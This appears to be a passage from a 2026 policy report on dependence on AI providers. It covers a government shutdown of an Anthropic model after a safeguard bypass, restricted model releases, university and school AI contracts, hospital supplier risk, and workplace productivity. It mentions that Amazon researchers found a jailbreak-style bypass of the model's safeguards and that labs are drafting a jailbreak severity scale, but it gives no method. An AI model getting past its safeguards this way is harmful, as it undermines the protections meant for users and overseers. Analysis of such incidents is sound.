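The shutdown is weak evidence of dependence. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said its other models would keep working, which implies that Glasswing partners could still use Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

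Customers whose software automatically adopted the newest model were more exposed. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their internal tools for connections to Fable and reroute them. It warned that even a switch to another Claude model might require new checks against data rules, customer contracts and industry regulations. Opus 4.8 was the obvious fallback, but public figures are lacking on how many customers used it, went to a competitor or waited.

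The lack of warning is more worrying than the loss of access. Customers usually get 60 days' notice, but this time they lost access on a Friday evening with almost none. The same order against Opus 4.8 would have been a much better test of dependence, and probably much more harmful, because customers had had longer to build that model into their work.

Later events suggest that many Fable customers could have switched to another model. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable from its subscriptions after a short introductory period and charge for it separately, but in July it made the model part of its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change mainly to competition from OpenAI's new model, Sol. This is one software blogger's interpretation, but Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its offer if its customers could not leave.

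Foreign governments worried more about who controlled the models than about lost work. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* reports that France's Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs, an official body, called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch". Fried argues that European governments and organisations should now treat frontier models as critical digital infrastructure and plan for losing them at short notice. Allies had some reason for concern, because the approval on June 26 covered US organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those overseas.

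There is much less evidence about foreign companies. The Cairo Review predicts that this sort of intervention will make open models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, because users see them as less exposed to decisions in Washington. That is plausible, but an 18-day ban on a new model may not have lasted long enough for many companies to move their work.

### Amazon's part in the order

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, wrote the report that led to the order, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly took the concern to US officials. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, because developers rely on a handful of them to train, run and monitor their models.

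Anyone with an account could use Fable, so Amazon did not need its position as a cloud provider to find the bypass. Its standing probably mattered more afterwards, because few outside researchers could have got a federal department to act within three days of a launch.

A quick route to officials is useful when a danger is real, but a cloud provider is not neutral, because it earns money from the models it hosts. Amazon also develops its own models. No public evidence shows that Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor, and the company later helped Anthropic and the government review the findings.

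Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. Such a scale could have given officials a reason to wait, although the companies drafting it would also be judging their own products.

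### The government's request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed the government its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before launching it. Officials asked for a limited release, and on June 26 the company released Sol to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the criteria were unclear. OpenAI complied, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to such a process becoming "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from defenders.

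The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the government had run tests and raised problems for the company to address, and that OpenAI had made "many" changes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that Altman did not describe the changes. Without details, outsiders cannot judge whether they made Sol safer. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal called the changes significant and added that both OpenAI and Anthropic considered the government's actions excessive for the problems it had found.

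A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This was formally correct, because an executive order Trump had signed on June 2 made testing before release voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, which made a request much harder to refuse. Complaints about these improvised decisions later led officials to consider an independent watchdog.

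For almost two weeks, the government had a say in who could use a powerful model first, a choice that OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. Officials in an elected administration have a better claim to make that choice than a company does, but these officials published no clearer criteria than the companies had.

### Dangerous abilities and dependent defenders

In both cases the government intervened because of the danger of what the models could do, not because anyone depended on them. The argument for some state involvement is strong for Mythos. It can find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which could do great damage if misused, and Anthropic itself withheld it for that reason. Testing before release and limits on access are reasonable responses. The argument for shutting down Fable is much weaker on the public evidence, because the bypass seems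 to have given users nothing they could not get elsewhere.

Dependence on a model would be a separate reason to intervene, and would call for keeping the model available. Defenders' dependence is unusual because the capability they need varies with what attackers have. An older model may be good enough until attackers get a better one. Defenders therefore need early access to a model near the frontier, but not necessarily one from a particular developer.

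An alternative to Mythos Preview soon appeared. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. The two may not be fully interchangeable, because OpenAI also said that Sol had not built a complete working attack on the Chrome or Firefox browser code by itself.

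If officials had given more weight to dependence, they might have let vetted partners keep Mythos 5 while they investigated Fable. The order took the newest model away for two weeks from organisations, including American ones, that were repairing critical software. Officials could also have given Anthropic a few days to build a nationality check, so that its American customers could keep both models. That would have left the bypass open for a few more days, which would have been a serious risk only if weaker models could not do the same things.

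## Education: AI contracts for whole school and university systems

School systems often buy AI for everyone at once, so a single contract can give hundreds of thousands of students the same company's product. California State University (CSU), the largest public four-year university in the United States, has such a contract with OpenAI. Estonia has a national programme for its upper secondary schools, called AI Leap. Schools don't need to roughly match an attacker's model, as security teams do, and last year's model can still explain fractions.

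### California State University

California State University bought ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities, in January 2025 for about $17 million over 18 months. In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year, as Local News Matters (2026) reported. The agreement covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff on 22 campuses, and is OpenAI's largest with any university.

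The new price for California State University (CSU) is about $24 per person per year, while an individual subscription costs $240. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, found in public records that CSU paid $15 million for 500,000 users, or $30 each, in the last year of the first contract.

DeHoyos writes in the student opinion piece *A dirty secret in disguise* that the university's chief procurement officer signed the first contract on behalf of the trustees and without faculty consent. CSU did not invite competing bids, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). In KPBS's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026), an officer of the statewide student association said the announcement shocked her because she had expected the chancellor's office to meet with the association.

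Sonoma State, one of the campuses, tells users that OpenAI encrypts their data and does not train models on their conversations, and that the plan allows custom limits on how long data is kept (Sonoma State University's *How does OpenAI ensure data privacy and security for educational institutions?*). Public accounts of the contract do not explain what OpenAI would owe the university if OpenAI ended the service early.

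By September 2025, students and staff had activated more than 140,000 accounts, according to The Orion, the student newspaper at the Chico campus. Torres (2026) reported in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* that a year later the activation rate was about 47 percent. Activation is a weak measure of use because someone who logged in once counts the same as someone who logs in every day. In a 2025 survey, 84 percent of the students who responded said they used ChatGPT, but anyone can use the basic version for free. CSU's public figures cover sign-ups and opinions and do not measure learning.

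In January 2026, faculty opponents delivered a petition to cancel the contract, arguing that ChatGPT Edu was "not designed, trained, or optimized for education". They also object to the cost, since CSU faces $144 million in budget cuts. One professor cited lawsuits that link ChatGPT to suicide and psychological harm, and warned that giving it to every student could leave CSU's legal position unclear. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, said that CSU implies ChatGPT is safe by distributing it, though people suspect it is very dangerous to a small share of its users. Students at San Diego State were still protesting against the contract in October (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

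CSU replies that the contract widens access and prepares students for the future. Two Chico State professors, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, argue that without it, some students would have to use the free version, which has tighter limits, and everyone's data would be less secure. This is a good argument for buying some protected chatbot, because 95 percent of the students surveyed already used AI tools. But it does not explain why CSU chose OpenAI without asking for other bids.

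### Estonia's AI Leap

AI Leap began in 2025 as a partnership between the Estonian state and private donors. Its pilot year covered 154 upper secondary schools, about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. The education ministry and private partners each paid half of the €4 million budget. The budget covered the whole programme, including teacher training, so the AI companies' fees cannot be calculated from it.

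The programme made deals with both OpenAI and Google, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. The law firm RASK helped AI Leap prepare the contracts and carry out the procurement, but it has not disclosed how long the contracts last or how either side can end them. Schools then signed up individually.

Teachers received premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025. Students got their app in late January 2026, after the law changed to give schools a legal basis for using AI in formal teaching. The app runs on ChatGPT but works more like a tutor. If a student requests an essay on Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for. OpenAI may not train its models on students' conversations. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* cites AI Leap's director, Ivo Visak, as saying that all the data stays in Europe.

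The student app missed its usage targets. AI Leap wanted 80 percent of invited students to open accounts and 60 percent of account holders to use them each month. By May 2026, 12,417 of the 19,674 invited students (63 percent) had opened an account, and 5,705 account holders (46 percent) used the app that month, according to *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026). Teachers came closer to the targets, with 2,113 of the 5,174 invited using their version of ChatGPT that month.

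In a survey of 182 students, average satisfaction was 3.07 against a target of 4.2. Students complained that the app asked too many questions, and some said ordinary ChatGPT was better. The sample is small, and the complaint about questions may show only that the app tutors students as its designers intended, which would frustrate those who want a finished essay quickly.

The University of Tartu is running a randomised controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to find out whether the app helps students learn. More than 9,000 students are taking part. Researchers will combine the students' chat logs with standardised test results and track changes in motivation, persistence and study habits. Apolitical expected findings in late 2026, but Visak's timetable has interim results in the 2026/27 school year and full results a year later. The university leads the work, which matters because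 OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

AI Leap is expanding in the meantime. It planned to add 38,000 students this school year, in vocational schools and the new tenth grade. Younger pupils do not have the app yet, and their schools are starting with teacher training, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) in Õpetajate Leht, Estonia's teachers' newspaper.

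### If the supplier left, raised its price or changed the model

If OpenAI closed ChatGPT Edu in the middle of a term, most CSU students could switch to another chatbot the same day. They would lose the higher usage limits and the data terms in the university's contract, and perhaps their saved conversations. A lecturer who had built an assignment around a custom ChatGPT assistant would have to rewrite that assignment during the term. If OpenAI's whole service failed, free ChatGPT would be unavailable too, so a fallback has to come from another company.

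CSU's three-year term should protect it from price rises until mid-2029, but so far prices have been falling. On November 19, 2026, the University of California, a separate public system, announced its own agreement with OpenAI. The agreement costs $1.2 million a year (Daily Bruin, *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs*, 2026) and covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff for one year from December 1 (Faisal, *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026). That is about $2 per person, less than a tenth of what CSU pays. The two agreements may include different amounts of use, but on price alone CSU seems to have committed too early.

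The low price may not last, since the University of California has to renew after a year, when far more people may be used to the product. Suppliers can also change what a customer gets for the money. One of the university's campuses renewed an earlier agreement at $144 per person per year, down from $240, but the new terms added daily limits and a weekly allotment of credits (UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*). Estonian teachers have a similar worry, and Õpetajate Leht's *Õppejõu pilgu läbi* (2026) warns that a tool that was free in spring may cost money or have new restrictions by autumn.

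A change of model in the middle of a term would do little harm to a student who uses ChatGPT to brainstorm. It would matter much more if a university used the model for marking, because similar essays could get different grades before and after an update. AI Leap has some protection against unnoticed changes because it continuously tests its app against 19 criteria for good tutoring developed by Estonian educational psychologists.

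### How a contract creates dependence

Students and teachers usually start with free access, so they have little reason to compare products, and they form habits before the institution has to decide whether to renew. Lecturers then write course materials around one product's features. Each new assignment makes it a little harder to switch, and the university becomes dependent on the product without anyone having decided that it should.

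Stored work has a similar effect. The University of Tartu has its own one-year agreement for ChatGPT Edu, which ends on December 5, 2026. The university gives staff instructions for transferring data from an older ChatGPT account into the new one (University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education*), but these do not help someone who wants to move to Gemini.

Staff training can make it harder or easier for a school to switch AI products. AI Leap planned to give teachers their licences after its training sessions, but the ministry's partner also offered workshops on what AI is, according to ERR News' *How will Estonia's new AI initiative change schools?*. Teachers who learn to check a chatbot's answers can use that skill with any supplier's product, while knowing ChatGPT's menus is less useful elsewhere.

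Estonia has done more than CSU to make it possible to change suppliers. Its teachers already have two, and a third of teachers surveyed in spring 2026 used Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). The pilot plan included writing a master prompt (a set of standing instructions for the model) and then choosing between adapted models (Visak, 2025). AI Leap could give much the same instructions to another company's model and test it against the same 19 criteria. The Institute of the Estonian Language also compares how well different models handle the country's language and culture, which would help in choosing a replacement.

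Even so, independent experts led by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics listed dependence on outside suppliers among the programme's risks, along with rising costs, outages and data leaks. AI Leap, which commissioned the analysis, replied that it was already reducing several of the risks (Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026)). It named measures on teaching and language but no plan for losing a supplier.

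A contract could deal with much of this by keeping the same model available until the end of a term unless there is a safety problem, requiring notice that fits the academic year, and letting students export their work in ordinary file formats. These provisions would cost a supplier little, and a buyer as large as CSU is in a good position to ask for them.

### Public accountability

A public university has to justify its purchases in ways a private company does not. Competitive bidding, for example, makes it compare products and explain its choice. CSU skipped this step for its first contract, and by the renewal many of its staff and students already had OpenAI accounts. Open records worked better, because they let LAist compare CSU's price with those of other public universities and show that CSU paid far less per student. AI Leap also deserves credit for publishing figures that show it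 missed its own targets.

US federal law restricts how schools and colleges share students' education records. Parents hold most of the rights over those records until the student turns 18 or enters college, when those rights pass to the student. Estonia's students are mostly minors, and the rules protecting their data helped delay the app until the law changed. The same data would be valuable for research on learning, and Visak described a growing debate about whether it is ethical for researchers to use it.

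Teachers and students have had less say over the contracts than over how to use the tools. The University of California's faculty leaders asked for a delay, but the university signed anyway. In Estonia, AI Leap and two youth organisations began holding discussions with students in March 2026, after the app had reached schools. The 950 students who took part, at 18 schools, most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates (Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026)). Parents get information from AI Leap, but there is little sign that they had a say in choosing the suppliers. Teachers' and students' weak position in the procurement is less serious because they can still decide individually how much to use the app.

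### How central AI suppliers are to education

OpenAI is not yet functionally central to education in either system. More than half of the people CSU pays for had not activated an account by September 2026, and about seven in ten invited Estonian students did not use the app in May. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 33 students and teachers at five schools and found that people at some schools did not know how to create an account (Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026)). Lessons would continue without the tool, and students who missed it could switch to another.

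AI in general has changed teaching more than any one supplier has. In Visak's spring survey of 880 Estonian teachers, 71 percent had changed homework because of AI and 31 percent had changed how they assess students. Those teachers would still need the new homework if AI Leap ended, because their students would keep using other chatbots.

The answer could differ for particular uses. A blind student who relies on a model to describe diagrams may be unable to follow a course without it, and the university would still have a legal duty to make the course accessible. A department that marks thousands of essays with one model could miss its grading deadline if that model became unavailable. Neither CSU nor AI Leap has published figures on how common such uses are, so some serious dependence may not show up in the overall numbers.

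Dependence would grow fastest if universities replaced teaching assistants with chatbots, because they would have no staff to fall back on. CSU faculty have been pushing for protection against being replaced by AI tools (Zinshteyn, 2026, *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*). They want to protect their jobs, but this protection would also keep people at the university who could do the work without AI.

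## Healthcare: what a supplier's failure does to hospitals

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, a company that passes bills and payments between medical providers and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, also runs a large US health insurer. On February 21, 2024, criminals locked Change's computer systems and demanded a ransom. The attack gives unusually good evidence of what happens when hospitals across a country lose the same private supplier, though it had nothing to do with AI.

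### The attack on Change Healthcare

Between a third and a half of US medical claims passed through Change, which processed $1.5 trillion in claims a year, according to Fortune (2024). The company also checked patients' insurance, sent insurers requests to approve treatment in advance, and handled pharmacies' prescription claims. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* counts more than 100 critical functions at Change.

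Some customers depended on Change only indirectly. Fortune describes the owner of a physical therapy clinic whose billing firm used Change to submit claims. When he saw his depleted bank account in early March, after hackers had hit Change, he thought someone had hacked him.

The attackers had got in on February 12 with stolen login details, through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity. UnitedHealth did not know at first how they had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres. The company's chief executive told the Senate that this kept the attack from spreading but was "extremely disruptive" (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). UnitedHealth paid a ransom and still had to rebuild much of Change's technology from scratch.

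Services recovered at very different speeds. By March 7, 99 percent of pharmacies could process claims again. By May 1, medical claims were moving at nearly normal levels across the country, partly because providers had found other ways to submit them, but Change's own payment processing was still at 86 percent of its earlier level. In a letter, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden complained that a pathology practice in Oregon was still waiting for blocked payments in late June. The clearinghouse was not fully restored until November. TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack* (2024) reported that some other functions were still incomplete then.

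UnitedHealth lent providers $8.5 billion interest-free while they waited, according to *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse* in Becker's Hospital Review. Few suppliers have a parent company that could lend that much.

The American Hospital Association surveyed all US hospitals less than three weeks into the outage and published the results in *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024). Of the nearly 1,000 hospitals that replied between March 9 and 12, 94 percent reported a financial impact and 74 percent a direct impact on patient care. Nearly 40 percent said patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in insurers' approvals and similar checks. Two-thirds found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse, and 81 percent said their workarounds were only somewhat successful.

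These figures may be too high, because hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply and the association was pressing the government for help at the time. The association also reports that 60 percent of hospitals needed two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change was fully working again. The survey closed months before Change was fully restored, so those answers must have been forecasts.

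Witty called Change a relatively small company, according to The Spokesman-Review. It was small compared with its parent, but it played a central role because it stood between so many providers and the insurers who paid them.

### How widely hospitals use AI

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 81 percent of US hospitals used some form of AI and 77 percent used generative AI, the kind that produces text. The estimates are based on answers from 2,203 hospitals to a survey that ran from April to October 2025. The most common use was writing notes from a recording of a patient's visit.

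| Use of AI | Share of hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from recorded visits | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 54% |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Drafting discharge summaries | 34% |
| Drafting requests for insurers' approval | 30% |

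Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown fast, though a little slower than these figures suggest. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals used generative AI built into their patient-record system in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61 percent, not 77.

This survey counts a hospital as a user even if only one department has the tool, so the figures show how widely AI has spread, not how much work would stop without it. Not all of this AI comes from companies like OpenAI. Note-taking tools need language models, but tools that predict sepsis or read scans have usually run on specialised models.

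A 2026 survey by the American Medical Association found that 81 percent of physicians use AI (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). Abridge, which sells a note-taking tool, works with more than 300 health systems (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*).

AI developers have also begun selling directly to hospitals. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (2026). In September, OpenAI let hospitals connect ChatGPT for Healthcare to their patient records. Launch partners for the connection include the hospital chain HCA Healthcare and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026).

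Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes Change Healthcare, announced in July 2026 that it was deploying Claude to reduce administrative work. *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims* (Pennic, 2026) reported that this would include claims processing, but *Optum partners with Anthropic* (Becker's Payer Issues) noted that Optum had given no specific uses or timetable. There is no public evidence that Change's clearinghouse itself relies on Claude.

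### From the clinician to the cloud

Epic, which has 42 percent of the US hospital market for patient-record software, released its own note-taking tool in February 2026. Epic's phone or tablet app captures the audio of a doctor's visit with a patient. Microsoft's technology transcribes it, identifies the speakers and supplies parts of the note. Epic then assembles the final note and puts it in the patient's record. An Epic spokesperson described this division of labour in Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025), while the tool was still in development.

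Epic also depends on other suppliers. In a statement about its note-taking tool, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, the company said it uses "a variety of different models through the Microsoft Azure platform", which is Microsoft's cloud. The statement does not name the models, though Epic's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of the language models in its products. A hospital that signs one contract with Epic therefore also depends on Microsoft and at least one AI developer, and it may not know which developer.

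The developer could even change from one patient to the next. Microsoft (2026) offers Azure customers a "Model Router" that can choose between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude for each request. There is no evidence that Epic uses the router, but a software company that used it could send one note to OpenAI's model and the next to Claude without the hospital noticing.

National surveys do not fill this gap, because they record who made each tool but not whose model it runs on. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85 percent had tools from outside companies, 61 percent had tools from their record-system vendor and 29 percent had made their own. Richwine and colleagues think most of the home-made tools are adapted from commercial models, so even a hospital that built its own may depend on a developer. A hospital might also keep Abridge as a backup for Epic and discover in an outage that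 both relied on the same cloud.

Some AI use doesn't go through the hospital. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, points out that clinicians can use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini even when their employer has neither chosen nor managed these tools.

An organisation that knows which models it uses can prepare for losing them. Duke University runs a service that gives users access to AI models by name. Duke OIT's *Action Required* (2026) lists eight OpenAI models due to retire in July and August and tells users to update their applications before then. A hospital with a finished note-taking product has to trust the vendor to prepare for such changes. Relying on the vendor also has an advantage, since Epic can replace a model once for all its customers, and a small hospital with two IT staff would probably handle the change worse.

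### What health law covers

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A tool that marks suspected strokes on brain scans generally needs the agency's clearance before sale, and its maker must report certain malfunctions. Software that only writes notes or prepares bills generally falls outside these rules.

The agency reviews the finished product but does not supervise a developer that only supplies a general-purpose model to the product's maker. That developer can retire the model on whatever notice its contract allows. Device law may even slow the recovery, because a maker that replaces the model in a cleared tool may need a new review.

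Health privacy law reaches further down the supply chain because its duties extend to companies that handle patient data for a hospital's suppliers. Under HIPAA, a 1996 federal law, a hospital needs a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patient records on its behalf, and the supplier needs one with its own subcontractors. A supplier that discovers a breach must tell the hospital within 60 days, according to the federal health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. HIPAA also requires backup and emergency plans to keep patient data available. But a developer could meet all these duties and still withdraw the model that a hospital's software uses.

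After the attack on Change, the department investigated whether a data breach had occurred and whether Change and UnitedHealth had followed HIPAA. The investigation mattered to patients but did little for clinics whose income had stopped. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union can directly oversee technology suppliers that many banks share. US health regulators have no comparable power over AI developers, even though the government classes healthcare as a critical sector.

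### Extra paperwork and delayed treatment

If a note-taking tool stops working, doctors can type their notes. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of hospital technology, cites a multi-site study in which adopting such tools saved clinicians 13.4 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Clinicians also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Losing those gains would annoy doctors and cost hospitals money, but it would delay few treatments.

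The failure of a radiotherapy supplier was much worse for patients. Cyberattacks on the company's cloud storage affected more than 40 health systems, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. At one of them, Yale New Haven Health, more than 200 cancer patients could not be treated for over a week, and the health system had to transfer patients to other hospitals.

Losing paperwork can also delay treatment that requires it, as happened with insurers' approvals in 2024. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in the French town of Dax that disabled the hospital's digital records of sterilised equipment. Staff could no longer verify that instruments were safe, so the hospital cancelled operations.

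An AI tool that drafts approval requests is less critical than the system that delivers them, because staff can write the requests themselves. But they would be slower, and a hospital that had cut its billing staff could build up a backlog that kept patients waiting.

Some AI failures could delay treatment without anyone noticing. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* describes a hospital where AI picks out unexpected findings in radiology results and prompts staff to follow up. Epic says the hospital detects 69 percent of lung cancers early, compared with a national average of 46 percent. This is a vendor's comparison and does not show how much of the difference comes from the AI. But if a model update made the tool miss more findings, some patients would start treatment later.

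### How AI compares with Change Healthcare

Hospitals can probably replace an AI model more easily than they could replace Change. A new clearinghouse needs working connections to both the hospital and its insurers, while a new model doesn't require insurers to change anything. In 2024 many providers switched clearinghouses, but technical requirements or contracts with Change stopped others, as The Spokesman-Review reported.

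Epic already uses several models and lets customers choose other companies' note-taking tools. A hospital can also run a model itself. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines and connected it to Epic. Over five months, 1,028 people used it, mostly to find information, summarise records and draft notes. But the hospital had built and tested the system in advance. A hospital that started building one during an outage would not have a replacement ready in time.

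The record system is much harder to replace than the AI model, since changing it means moving every patient's records and retraining the staff. A hospital may therefore depend heavily on Epic, and perhaps on Microsoft's cloud, but only lightly on any one AI developer.

Recovery should also be faster after an ordinary AI outage, which usually lasts hours. An attack on a developer or its cloud could take much longer to resolve, because hospitals might disconnect to protect themselves, as UnitedHealth disconnected Change, and wait until they were sure it was safe to reconnect. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days, though an attack on an outside AI supplier would leave more of the hospital's own systems working. If an attack exposed patients' data, a backup model would not restore their privacy. The attack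 on Change affected the data of about 192.7 million people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*.

No AI developer's failure has yet disrupted hospitals on the scale that Change's did, and the evidence about AI comes mostly from surveys of who uses it. A similar survey of clearinghouses in 2023 would have shown that Change had many customers, but not how badly they would cope without it.

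The national survey also ended in October 2025, before Epic released its note-taking tool and before OpenAI and Anthropic launched their products for hospitals. If hospitals have since booked more patients per doctor because notes take less time, going back to typing would be harder than the 13-minute figure suggests. Hospitals could test how hard it would be by turning the tools off for a day, much as they already rehearse for losing the record system.

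## Work: how much output depends on one AI provider

Researchers in South Korea asked ten people who rely heavily on AI at work, including students, a junior programmer and an English teacher, to go without AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*). The participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and settled for worse writing. They often underestimated how long a job would take them unaided. Some asked other people for help, and two found this more helpful than a chatbot.

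The researchers chose people who already depended on AI, so the results may not apply to the average worker. The participants also gave up every chatbot at once, whereas in an ordinary ChatGPT outage they could have used Claude or Gemini. One participant already switched between ChatGPT and Grok rather than ask a person. Dependence on AI is therefore easier to demonstrate than dependence on a single provider.

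### Who uses AI at work

In the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent of US workers used AI in their jobs and 15 percent used it daily, as Kemp reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* for the polling company Gallup. Workers used it most for writing, research and problem-solving, but those who used it for coding and automation reported the largest productivity gains. By August, daily use had reached 16 percent, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* indicator.

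Spending is much more uneven than use. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for US businesses, tracks what its customers buy. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1 percent of spenders was about $10,200. That top 1 percent, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, provides 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

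Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now generate 80 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. This figure comes from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. But Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' use of AI still drops sharply at weekends, which suggests that people start and supervise most of this work. If an agent stops, someone is usually around to notice and open another tool.

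### How much time AI saves

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with models of different ages. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8 percent. The quality of people's AI-assisted work did not improve with newer models, although the quality of the models' unassisted work did. On tasks like these, a firm that had to fall back on last year's model would lose some speed and probably little quality. The experiment may understate the value of agents, which its design did not capture well.

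In one trial of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, programmers with the tool finished a set task about 56 percent faster. In another, a field experiment at two companies, they completed about 26 percent more tasks. A later study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy and light Copilot use. Engineers completed more changes to the company's code in the heavy weeks, even for the same amount of coding time. However, they may have used Copilot more in weeks when the work happened to suit it, and Microsoft has an interest in the result.

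Studies outside controlled experiments tend to find smaller gains from AI. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, concludes that programmers' gains have been modest overall and that the additional code has led to more discussion and coordination. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* links Danish surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. It reports no detectable effect on either and rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, even for intensive users and workers who reported large gains.

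The Danish result suggests caution about extrapolating from the time saved on one task to a whole economy. AI may still have saved time, because a worker who finishes a report early may do more work in the same hours for the same pay, and the records would not show the difference. The data also largely predate the agents that businesses bought in 2026.

### When Italy banned ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. The ban is better evidence about the effects of losing one provider than any of the productivity trials, because everyone in the country lost the same product at once and other AI tools stayed legal.

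*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared the activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 people from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by 6.4 percent, with the largest losses among novices. The study counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes, so it measured how active programmers were but not the value of their work.

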